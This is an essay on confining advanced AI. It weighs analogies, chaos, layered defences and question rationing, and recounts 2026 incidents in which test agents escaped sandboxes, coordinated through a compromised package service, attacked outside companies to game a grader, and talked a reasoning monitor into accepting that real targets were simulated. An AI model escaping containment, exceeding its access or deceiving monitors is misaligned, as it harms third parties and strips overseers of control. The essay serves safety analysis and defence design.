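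A chimpanzee has no theory of electricity, so it could not have considered radio. Humans have theories covering electricity, heat, sound and everything else likely to matter in the laboratory, so they may have missed much less than a chimpanzee would.

*strong uncontainability* gives an example of what such knowledge can rule out. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry precisely and know why they hold, so it is reasonable to believe that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The entry also mentions the Fermi paradox, which asks why people see no sign of alien civilizations. The absence of alien visitors would be even harder to explain if there were an easy way to travel faster than light, so it is weak evidence that even the most capable agents face some known limits.

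The entry's reply is that people in the tenth century could not foresee the twentieth, although people in both centuries belonged to the same species, and that people today have little reason to expect to be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. The warning is fair, but new theories usually leave well-tested everyday results nearly unchanged. Einstein's theory of gravity gives almost the same prediction for a falling apple as Newton's. So a future discovery in physics may well not provide a way out of a shielded room.

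People can know the rules of a system without knowing everything that follows from them. The Spectre attacks required no new physics, and the engineers who designed the processors had access to every relevant fact. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 were also in systems that experts had already studied. Tic-tac-toe is unusual because people can work out all the consequences of its rules. They can't do this for a modern processor, and they don't even have precise rules for human psychology.

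Science therefore makes a hidden air conditioner much less likely, but it offers less protection against a hidden floppy-drive fault. The argument about layers requires only that a fault of this kind be possible, so the objection doesn't refute it. The objection does more to weaken the chimpanzee comparison, which encourages people to imagine that any route they have overlooked must be as far beyond them as radio is beyond a chimpanzee.

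A comparison between people of different centuries may be more accurate than one between humans and chimpanzees. Given enough time, a teacher could have explained air conditioning to an eleventh-century scholar, but not to a chimpanzee. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have methods that people could not understand even after seeing them. If people could understand them, the laboratory's staff might learn from a failed escape attempt and close the route. If not, the staff would be like the chimpanzees, who might watch a human use a radio every day and still not know what to take away.

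### More than one kind of ability

Comparisons with chimpanzees, mice and lions suggest a ladder of intelligence, with animals below humans and superintelligence above them. Foresight Institute's *The Black Box Fallacy* likens this to the medieval Great Chain of Being, which ranked beasts, men, angels and God, and says the idea explains very little. The essay predicts that groups of human-level minds with different specialities could do most superhuman tasks as well as one enormous mind could.

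In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also think that no single scale can rank every mind. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments, and there are a great many possible goals and environments, with no non-arbitrary way to decide how much each should count. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that is superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others. Russell invented the gorilla problem, but he agrees that a single scale doesn't apply to AI.

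In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (2014), Martin, Bhui and colleagues had pairs of chimpanzees play a guessing game on touch screens. Each player pressed Left or Right. The Matcher earned food if the two choices were the same, and the Mismatcher earned food if they differed. Neither knew the other's rewards at the start.

Game theory predicts an equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In one version, known as the inspection game, the Mismatcher should choose Right 80% of the time. This is the equilibrium if a Matcher earns four times as much for matching on Left as for matching on Right, because the two choices are then equally good for the Matcher:

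0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

If the Mismatcher chose Right less often than this, the Matcher could gain by always choosing Left. Chimpanzees in the Mismatcher's role chose Right 79% of the time. Across both roles, the chimpanzees' choices differed from the prediction by an average of 2 percentage points, compared with about 13 for two groups of humans who played the same version.

Martin and colleagues interpret this result cautiously. The chimpanzees were mothers playing against their own children, while the humans played against strangers. The chimpanzees also played many more rounds, although their play was still closer to the prediction than the humans' when only their first 400 rounds were counted. The humans could not talk, which deprived them of one of their greatest advantages. And the chimpanzees never played against humans, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have won.

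Even so, chimpanzees seem to be at least as good as humans at choosing unpredictably, which is a useful skill for a guard. Suppose a prison has two doors, and a guard can watch only one of them each night. A clever prisoner may beat a guard who follows a pattern. But a guard who secretly tosses a coin will be at the right door for half of all attempts on average, however intelligent the prisoner is. A less capable guard can therefore limit a more capable prisoner to a known average success rate, but the coin doesn't help if the prisoner finds a third door.

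So even though ability comes in many kinds, an AI may still find a route its designers missed. It doesn't have to surpass them on every scale, or on any overall scale. It only needs to be better than they are at finding flaws in these particular layers, which some AI systems may already be. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people will fail to appreciate what it is up to, so strangeness could make the problem worse.

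Uneven abilities could also help the designers. If even very capable systems sometimes fail at tasks that people find obvious, an AI might find a brilliant way through the emulator and then set off an alarm with a simple mistake. The designers shouldn't rely on this, but they should test the abilities that an escape would need instead of asking whether the AI is "smarter than humans".

### Limits on any mind

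Some tasks that seem to require only enough intelligence are impossible for any mind. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers a popular kind of story in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes the operator's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a long series of events that ends in the AI's victory. Such a plan would fail because some of the events would be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start soon grow into large ones.

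AI Impacts demonstrates this with a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces between three round disks. Let *R* be the radius of each disk and *L* the shortest distance between any two. If the ball's path is off by a small distance *d* when it reaches one disk, it will be off by at least

(2*L*/*R*) × *d*

when it reaches the next. With *R* = 2 cm and *L* = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. Suppose that the first error is only 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces it has grown to

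5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm,

which is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk at all. Better cameras and a more precise launch would help for a few bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from reducing the first error much below the width of an atom, so a superintelligence would reach the same limit.

Parts of the human brain also seem to behave chaotically, often in less than a second. An AI might simulate an operator and test thousands of arguments on the simulation until one worked. But if the relevant parts of the brain are chaotic, the simulation would soon stop matching the real operator. AI Impacts concludes that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers fear.

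But skilled pinball players still beat beginners. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, and avoid the disks when they can. A confined AI could similarly prefer routes that require little prediction, such as exploiting a software fault, which usually responds the same way every time. Persuasion doesn't require a perfect simulation either, since AI systems have beaten champion debaters without modeling anyone's neurons. AI Impacts itself thinks it unlikely that people aided by specialized AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence, because intelligence still gives some advantage in chaotic systems.

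Chaos helps the designers more when it is combined with their layered precautions. People can influence a chaotic system if they keep adjusting what they do. Controlling the weather, for instance, would require responding to the growing errors every day. An AI that chats with its operators can make such adjustments, but one that answers a fixed list of questions and is reset after each answer can't see how its last answer affected anyone. It would have to plan the whole effect in advance, and chaos makes that much harder.

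### An orangutan with a wire

In 1968, an orangutan called Fu Manchu and his companions repeatedly escaped from their enclosure at the zoo in Omaha, Nebraska. Fu Manchu would climb down into a dry moat, pull back the edge of a furnace-room door and slip the latch with a piece of wire, which he hid in his mouth between escapes. The keepers assumed somebody had left a door unlocked, and the head keeper, Jerry Stones, was ready to dismiss the person responsible.

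Here the captive belonged to the less capable species. Every keeper would have understood how to open a latch with a wire, but they overlooked the possibility because they didn't expect it of an orangutan. If an escape needs so little intelligence, the comparison with chimpanzees may seem irrelevant. Perhaps enclosures fail for ordinary reasons, and the remedy is better latches.

The case weakens one use of the comparison. Threat models can be incomplete without a large gap in intelligence, so such a gap can't be what makes them incomplete. Arbital makes the same point about AI, noting that a program less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching among possibilities that people find difficult to handle.

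Laboratory staff have to take the risk of a missed escape route seriously even for AIs much weaker than a superintelligence. A more capable captive would presumably find more routes than Fu Manchu did, and could combine them.

The zoo could also recover from an escape and learn from it, which a laboratory might not be able to do. The orangutans were easy to find and could not copy themselves, so the keepers could put them back, search for the cause and eventually discover the wire. An AI that had copied itself to other computers might be impossible to recapture, and a plausible explanation like the unlocked door could delay the search for the real cause.

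### Where the comparison runs out

If the chimpanzees had dropped the human into a deep, smooth-walled pit with no tools, instead of building a cage, the human would still know about radio, keys and many other things that the chimpanzees did not, but would be unable to get out. In the usual story, the storyteller gives the cage a lock that the human can open and gives the human something to open it with.

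The chimpanzees' threat model is equally incomplete in both cases. They have no idea that radio exists, and testing the pit with other chimpanzees would not reveal it. The comparison is good evidence that a list of threats can look complete to everyone who wrote it and still omit whole categories, but it is not evidence that a particular prison can be escaped, because a threat missing from the list may also be impossible to carry out from inside.

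The chimpanzee analogy also doesn't show how capable the laboratory's AI is relative to its staff. The gap could be like the one between a chimpanzee and a human, between people from different centuries, or between a guard and a slightly cleverer prisoner. If AI testers kept getting past the precautions by routes the staff had missed, the staff would have direct evidence that their foresight was incomplete and would not need the analogy. The most direct evidence would come from a capable AI that was trying to get something done on the other side of a barrier its designers trusted.

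## How OpenAI's isolated test environment failed in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and that observers regard the case as the first real example of the loss of control researchers had long worried about.

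The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that it never meant to release. The internal model was responsible for most of what followed. Each attempt at a task used a separate agent, a copy of a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks.

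### The layers and what they depended on

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it called the environment "highly isolated". Each agent worked in its own container, which looks to the agent like a whole computer. The designers controlled network access separately, so no container could connect directly to the internet. But agents often need extra software, which they could request from a package service, a third-party program that OpenAI ran on its own network. The service fetched software from public sites and passed it on.

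| Layer | Purpose | What had to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| A separate container for each run | Keep agents away from other systems and from each other | Agents in different containers share no place to leave information |
| Network controls | Deny direct internet access | Nothing the agents can reach will go online for them |
| Package service | Supply software without contact with public sites | Agents can use the service only to get software |
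| Security monitoring | Alert staff to suspicious activity | Staff understand the alert and stop the test if necessary |

OpenAI doesn't list its assumptions this way, but the third was the most important, and it was false. Many containers could reach the package service, and the service could reach the internet. Once agents could make the service do something other than deliver software, it undermined both the separation between containers and the network controls. This was a common-cause failure, even though the two layers looked quite different in the design.

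The package service was itself a precaution, since the alternative was to let every container contact public sites directly. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time.

### Ten weeks of warnings

The first signs came in the spring, while OpenAI was training the research model. On May 12, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By May 26, agents had also exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July security response did not know about the message board or did not see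 why it mattered.

On June 26, agents used a different flaw to gain administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The tool had detected the problem, but stopping the run depended on people who had no reason to expect anything like it.

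The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed on July 4. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time the investigators recognized that the service was compromised. They took it offline, and OpenAI repaired it over July 5 and 6. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

On July 8 agents regained internet access through a separate flaw, unknown to OpenAI, in the same service. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI received another alert about its own network on July 19, and on July 20 it recognized that the two companies were probably investigating the same intruder.

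By then nearly eight weeks had passed since the OpenAI team first noticed something wrong. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026). These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff members wrote the report with a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research.

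### What the July repair did

The repair closed the route that agents had used to take control of the service in June. It also revoked a credential that many agents had shared and limited what agents could ask the service to do. Rebuilding the service had the side effect of wiping the message board.

Each of these was a sensible response to the flaw OpenAI had found. In the numbered argument's terms, the staff added one route to *L*, their list, and blocked it. But *R*, the set of routes that existed, still included at least two more through the same service. Agents used one to get online on July 8 and another to regain administrator control by July 13. They also had a new message board within a day of the tests resuming.

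The staff could have closed all of these routes without knowing about any of them by removing the package service from the test environment, as OpenAI did after July 20. This is much easier to recommend in hindsight, and agents that can't install software can't do some of the tasks. But the staff already had a reason to consider it on July 6. Agents had just found a flaw in the service that its developer didn't know about, so they could quite likely find another.

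The repair also left the model unchanged. OpenAI had trained the research model in May and June, when agents were learning to exploit the same infrastructure. It later found that attempts to probe the surroundings had become more common over one of the training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. Rebuilding the service erased the agents' notes but did not remove these habits. Similarly, restoring an AI from a backup brings it back with the same disposition.

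The repair also did not remove the agents' reason to search. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

### How well the incident fits the argument

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, as engineers call an isolated environment of this kind, and the agents got out by combining flaws that the tests had not revealed. One of OpenAI's own lessons is that agents can build attack paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". This is very close to the conclusion that layers which are sound against a list need not make a sound whole. (A company in OpenAI's position has some incentive to describe a failure as hard to foresee, but the dates support the point fairly well without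 relying on its judgement.)

It is less clear that anything here was an unknown unknown. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the particular flaws in the package service, but any threat model should include the possibility that a program has an undiscovered flaw, like the one in the emulated floppy drive. The message board was one of Lampson's storage channels. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues had listed isolation between simultaneous tests as a requirement for containers. OpenAI also intended to keep most of its agents apart, so it had recognized the general requirement but missed a particular way of violating it.

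The incident is strong evidence that capable AIs can find routes that competent designers have overlooked. It is weak evidence that AIs can find routes people couldn't have understood, because investigators could explain what the agents had done once they looked at it.

A threat model can also go out of date without anyone making a new mistake. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), the engineer Daniel Alabi criticizes OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test, even though a long-running agent can acquire new abilities and create new risks as it works. OpenAI's precautions might have been adequate for models from a year earlier, which would probably have failed to exploit the same flaws.

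### Differences from the boxed superintelligence

The laboratory in the earlier examples has one AI, but OpenAI had many agents at once. A small chance of escape adds up over many agents just as it does over many questions. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, at least one would probably succeed, but without communication only one or two would get out on average. With a message board, all of them can use one agent's discovery. The agents could also continue each other's work, so a failed run might still help a later one. OpenAI presumably did not design the environment to confine a group that could learn from its members' attempts, and a reset after each task does little good if the next agent can read the last one's notes.

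Like the AI in Babcock and colleagues' *Super Mario* example, the agents were trying to get a higher score, not to be free. Many of them already had the answer, but they had read a published description of ExploitGym and believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it, so the effort gained them nothing.

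Some agents refused to take part after reading the message board, a few because they considered the attack unethical. This is a mildly encouraging sign about their training, but an agent's good motives only stop that agent from taking part, and hundreds of others carried on.

OpenAI had also lowered its safeguards for the test. Besides lacking filters, the agents did not have the instructions that OpenAI gives its public models, and nobody was running the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In experiments after the incident, restoring the public version's instructions and surrounding software could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These results suggest that the missing layers would have helped a lot.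 But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so their success on the same incident is weaker evidence of how they would perform on the next one.

Finally, the environment was much less strict than a sealed computer. A machine with no network link would have stopped the agents at the first step, whatever flaws its software had, so the incident is little evidence against sealed hardware. It does help explain why companies rarely use such hardware. Agents that write and test software need other software, and designers must secure each service that supplies it.

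### Was it ordinary misconfiguration?

After OpenAI's disclosure, other companies reported that their models had also got online during tests. A common interpretation is that these incidents were ordinary mistakes, in which somebody left a connection open and a model used it, and that the remedy is to check the settings.

Anthropic gave the fullest version of this interpretation on July 30, when it reported three incidents involving its own models. It pointed out that OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw, while its own had used an open path to the internet after being told they had no access. It concluded that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that connects a model to its tools. The incidents involved six test runs, about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic had reviewed.

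A month later, Anthropic acknowledged both kinds of failure in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For protection, the company had depended mostly on one precaution, setting up the test environment correctly. In a longer assessment, it also withdrew its original claim that the models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of a simulation. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its incident, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

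One of the monitors that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the incident because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the argument that the targets were simulated. The model's own caution and the monitor would both have failed because of the same bad argument, even though a designer might have counted them as two layers.

The assessment also added a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's July review had missed the records that contained it. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

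Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing firm, had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness in another company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta told the BBC that it was still investigating and would publish more (Ticong, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). Irregular had also provided the environment for the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July. Two companies that hire the same tester may therefore depend on the same layer of protection.

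In August, the American firm Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had got out of a test environment, reached the code-sharing site GitHub and copied the answers. It attacked nobody. Moonshot itself did not disclose an incident. 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！* (2026), an article from a Chinese business newspaper, explains that the environment blocked most websites but allowed a few, including GitHub, for maintaining software packages. The failed assumption, similar to OpenAI's, was that a connection provided for software would supply nothing else.

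Moonshot declined to comment to the newspaper. In its technical report on Kimi K3, published on July 27, the company had warned that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try to cheat.

The two organizations behind the Kimi test disagree about whose mistake it was. Frontier says it used the default settings of Inspect, a free testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the tool. If each is describing its own part accurately, each was relying on the other to close the connection.

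AISI had its own incident in July, when agents it had deliberately given internet access took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In its *Incident Report*, AISI says it had accepted this risk for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Some tasks wrongly appeared to have no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

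Anthropic's and Meta's models got online because their environments were misconfigured. Anthropic believes, probably correctly, that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Better checks would have taken little work compared with most of the precautions that writers on superintelligence propose.

But it doesn't fit OpenAI's case nearly as well. The package service was deliberately connected to the internet, and the agents got through it by exploiting flaws in its software. OpenAI itself has moved away from treating the matter as mainly a security problem, and in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* it attributes the intrusion to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late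 September the company had notified dozens of other organizations about unwanted activity by its models. Some critics think OpenAI still understates the problem. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company treats it as "mostly prosaic".

A misconfiguration also explains only why a model could reach the internet. Models differed a good deal in what they did there. Willison (2026) describes three cases at Google in which a model broke into a real company's systems during a test, then stopped once it determined that they were real.

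A misconfigured connection is still a route missing from the designers' list. Anthropic's staff believed the connection was closed, so they had no layer to deal with it being open. Like the orangutan's wire, it was ordinary but overlooked. If most missing routes are this ordinary, designers can find more of them by checking.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and began cutting off the research environment's network access. By July 23 it had reportedly shut down every run that used the research model's family, except for one version that it found and stopped on July 29. It ended all training of the model itself on July 25.

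OpenAI's longer-term plan assumes that any single component may fail, including through an unknown flaw. It calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and damage limitation. High-risk agents must now run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the virtual machine and another around the wider computer cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, and is making it harder for a compromised service to change its own network limits. It is also developing tools that use its own models to attack these defences regularly, because a change that looks harmless can open a gap in a previously secure environment.

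Two sets of network controls are better than one, particularly if a fault in the first doesn't give access to the second. It is harder to establish that they are independent. The same company designs both, probably with much the same threat model, and the monitoring system may depend on things an intruder can reach. During the July incident, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own network, and Axios reports that these included credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool. In its plan, OpenAI does recognize that attackers may target the controls themselves.

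OpenAI argues that with independent controls, a group of agents "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls". The events of the summer suggest that this is true only if someone stops the attack when the first control fails. The agents got past one control in May and another in June, kept what they had learned, and were still running in July.

OpenAI's changes to monitoring may therefore matter as much as the new barriers. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have tools in training or tests. It is also trying to reduce the agents' motive to look elsewhere by rewarding them for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken. Anthropic similarly asks its outside testers to confirm that each task has a solution, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin.

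On June 27, the staff who respond to alerts could let the run continue because nothing had convinced them that it was dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

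## What layered confinement can still achieve

OpenAI responded to the escape by adding more layers, although several had just failed. Adding layers can still make sense, because the case for layering has never depended on the layers being perfect.

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong considers it too extreme to say that researchers should work on preventing Oracle AIs instead of confining them because a clever enough one will talk its way out of any box. He argues that an AI with access to a factory could escape in countless ingenious ways, while a good physical box leaves only persuasion. This slightly overstates the protection, since a sealed computer still has a power cable. But the argument partly answers the problem of incomplete threat models, because the laboratory's staff don't need to list everything an AI might do with a robot arm, which they could never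 do, if it has no arm.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that people already rely on this approach with each other. A bank can employ cashiers who would like to be rich, as long as none of them can open the vault alone. Restricting an AI is harder because the restrictions have to keep up with its growing abilities, while cashiers' abilities stay much the same.

Confinement also makes an AI easier to switch off, because the laboratory knows exactly where it is. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quotes a reviewer, Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had neglected simple ways to switch an AI off, such as shutting down the power station. Turchin (2021) notes in *Catching Treacherous Turn* that switching off is becoming harder, because customers can't turn off Amazon's cloud and often don't know where it is.

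Armstrong's other main argument is that a safe Oracle needs a shorter specification than a safe free-acting AI. He roughly measures the difference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. By this measure, a safe free-acting AI is many orders of magnitude harder to specify, though he warns against taking the argument too literally.

In his own chapter, he cautions that designing safe goals for an Oracle is "not much simpler" than designing them for a free AI. Even "staying in the box" is hard to define, since the definition must allow the AI's waste heat to leave but rule out a laser beam. So confinement makes the task easier mostly through the walls, which hold the AI in without needing such a definition.

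Armstrong doesn't think confinement is enough. He calls his survey of control methods "a generally discouraging exercise", and *Thinking inside the box*, which he wrote with Sandberg and Bostrom, also finds considerable challenges with even this narrow kind of AI.

### Turchin's four levels

Turchin asked how much confinement could achieve if designers used every known idea at once. He took nuclear power plants as his model. A plant keeps its chain reaction at a steady level and has several kinds of defence in case the reaction starts to grow. In an AI, he most wanted to limit self-improvement.

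| Level | In a nuclear plant | For a confined AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe design | Fuel too weakly enriched to explode like a bomb | An AI that halts or reports an error when something goes wrong |
| 2. Monitoring and shutdown | Detectors that trigger emergency rods | Circuit breakers that stop an AI when it begins to improve itself or turn on its owners |
| 3. Isolation | A concrete building around the reactor | Sealed hardware, simulated worlds and narrow outputs |
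| 4. Remote measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Ways to stop an AI that has already escaped |

Most of the laboratory's precautions belong to the third level, in which Turchin has little faith. He thinks designers who end up needing isolation have probably already failed, and he gives isolation "something like 10 per cent probability" of stopping a malevolent AI.

Turchin has more hope for the second level, where designers try to catch what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, the moment when an apparently cooperative AI starts to work against its owners. An AI can't conceal its thoughts before it has decided to conceal them, so that decision might be visible. Turchin suggests copying the AI's reasoning to a remote, read-only log, which a simpler AI would search for topics such as escape or concealment. The opportunity might last only a millisecond, and the method needs an AI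 that reasons in a readable form. Models now write out much of their reasoning, but that reasoning can still mislead a monitor, as Anthropic found when one of its monitors accepted a model's argument that the model's targets were simulated.

Turchin would also set traps, such as fake source code that triggers an alarm if the AI tries to edit it, but he expects a more advanced AI to recognize them. Armstrong similarly considers traps important while an AI is under development and nearly useless once it is superintelligent. He compares them to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which was a useful test only because Adam and Eve were not smarter than God.

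The fourth level includes hidden switches that would halt an escaped AI if it read a certain string of data, which people could place all over the internet. The nuclear comparison is less encouraging here because radioactive contamination weakens as it spreads, while an escaped AI could gain resources.

Turchin credits layered defences for the fact that no nuclear power plant has ever exploded like a nuclear bomb, and notes that Chernobyl lacked several of them, including the containment building. But he attributes this record mainly to fail-safe design. Weakly enriched fuel can't produce a full nuclear explosion, whatever the operators have overlooked. The record is therefore good evidence for the first level, fail-safe design, but weaker evidence for adding the others, and AI designers don't have a comparable law of physics to build on.

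### Thirty weak measures

Each of Turchin's measures could be quite poor. He supposes that each has a 90% chance of failing, and that there are about 30 of them. If they fail independently, the chance that they all fail is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042,

so the stack would hold about 96% of the time. (His abstract counts more than 50 measures, which would reduce the chance of failure to about 0.5%.)

This depends heavily on independence, and many of the measures rely on the same thing. The circuit breakers, the traps and the search for forbidden topics all require a monitor to interpret the AI's behaviour correctly. Suppose that the 30 measures form five groups of six, and that the measures in each group always fail together. The chance that they all fail becomes

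0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Real measures would not be quite so closely linked, but even much weaker links would make 4% far too optimistic.

Some of the measures also conflict. Turchin proposes scrambling the AI's code so that the AI can't study and improve it, and acknowledges that this is the opposite of making an AI transparent. The laboratory would have to choose between some of the 30 measures, which he assumes designers can install separately and at no cost.

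Aviation is a more encouraging example. Turchin says that pilots typically make several mistakes an hour, yet accidents happen only about once in a million flights, because a second pilot and other safeguards catch the mistakes. He would require a group to approve any release of the AI, and build in delays so that operators have time to think. This should help against ordinary errors. It would help less against an AI that can influence the whole group, a problem that pilots don't face with hazards like weather.

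Turchin himself doubts that multiplying the failure rates is valid, because a sufficiently powerful AI might get through every stage or find a way around them all. He concludes that the full system could probably hold an AI of roughly human level but perhaps not a superintelligence, so its best use is to stop a human-level AI from becoming superintelligent. As an "intuitive bet", he puts the safe and useful level at about that of ten people working together, and he thinks an AI equal to more than 1,000 people would break most of the defences. He also limits his claim to a single program on one computer and excludes swarms. OpenAI's agents were closer to a swarm, since they shared their discoveries.

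### Rationing the questions

Turchin's scheme also limits how many times people can use the AI, because small risks add up. A 0.1% chance of escape per question came to about 63% over the laboratory's 1,000 questions. At the risk Turchin uses as an example, one in 10,000 per question, the total is only about 10%.

The staff could instead choose an acceptable total risk and calculate how many questions they can ask. If they will accept 5%, they can ask 51 questions at a risk of 0.1% each, or 512 at 0.01%. A new layer that cuts the risk per question to a tenth therefore lets them ask about ten times as many. This is a substantial benefit, even though no number of layers makes unlimited use safe.

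The limit on questions has to apply to all laboratories combined. If 20 laboratories each ask 1,000 questions, and each question carries a one in 10,000 risk of escape, the chance that at least one AI escapes is about 86%. Turchin expects that if millions of AIs run for many years, any containment system will eventually break.

Rationing doesn't help against every kind of risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the box has a flaw this AI would find immediately, and a 90% chance that it would never find a way out. The total risk is 10% whether the staff ask one question or 1,000. Turchin similarly thinks people could run an Oracle with an IQ of 100 a billion times without it taking over the world, but that an Oracle with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once. Rationing matters most between these extremes, where an AI could escape but would need some luck.

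People can also get more from each use. Turchin suggests asking the Oracle just once, for a program that searches for life-extending drugs, and then running that program instead. However, a program is far longer than a "yes" and has much more room for something harmful. The staff would be replacing many small risks with one that is larger and harder to assess.

Some harm can build up even if the AI never escapes, because people who use it come to rely on it. In Oberman's model, checking an adviser's influence once, at the start, gives no useful protection, since the influence can grow later. A permanent cap on the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice does limit the damage. Suppose each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the person, who values each round 5% less than the one before. The most they could gain in total is 1/0.05 = 20. If the advice never directs more than 1% of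 what they do, it can change their total by at most

0.01 / 0.05² = 4.

With a cap of 5%, the limit is 20, which offers no protection. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a cap has to be very tight when advice has lasting consequences. The laboratory might impose such a cap by letting the AI influence only a few of its projects.

### The price of a tighter box

If the laboratory blocked the screen as well, the AI couldn't mislead anyone, but there would be no reason to run it, because, as Bostrom observes, an AI has to interact with the world to be useful. Turchin thinks a very well isolated AI would be "rather useless", except for abstract mathematics. This exception is more valuable than he implies. A computer can often check a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it, but most of what people want from an Oracle is harder to check.

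The staff can weigh the value of an answer against the risk of asking for it. If a question has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to an escape that would cost $10 billion, the expected cost is $1 million. A promising cancer treatment would justify that, but a better advertising slogan probably wouldn't. This calculation is less helpful if an escape could be so disastrous that no answer would compensate for it, or if the staff can't estimate the risk well.

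Babcock and colleagues sort precautions by how much they interfere with research. Light containment, such as firewalls and ordinary virtual machines, costs little. Medium containment might include special hardware or extra supervisors whom the laboratory tests with drills. It slows the work but keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment might restrict the AI to a few yes-or-no answers, given in shuffled order. Babcock and colleagues expect that anyone who used heavy containment in a race between developers would fall behind.

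Researchers may also disable a precaution that gets in their way, so a container they can work with may be safer in practice than a stricter one they bypass. Turchin estimates that his full system, which would be at the strict end, could take hundreds or even thousands of people several years to build, cost billions of dollars, and be obsolete when it was finished. He expects simpler systems, which developers can build one module at a time, to become more popular even if they offer less protection.

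### Testing and buying time

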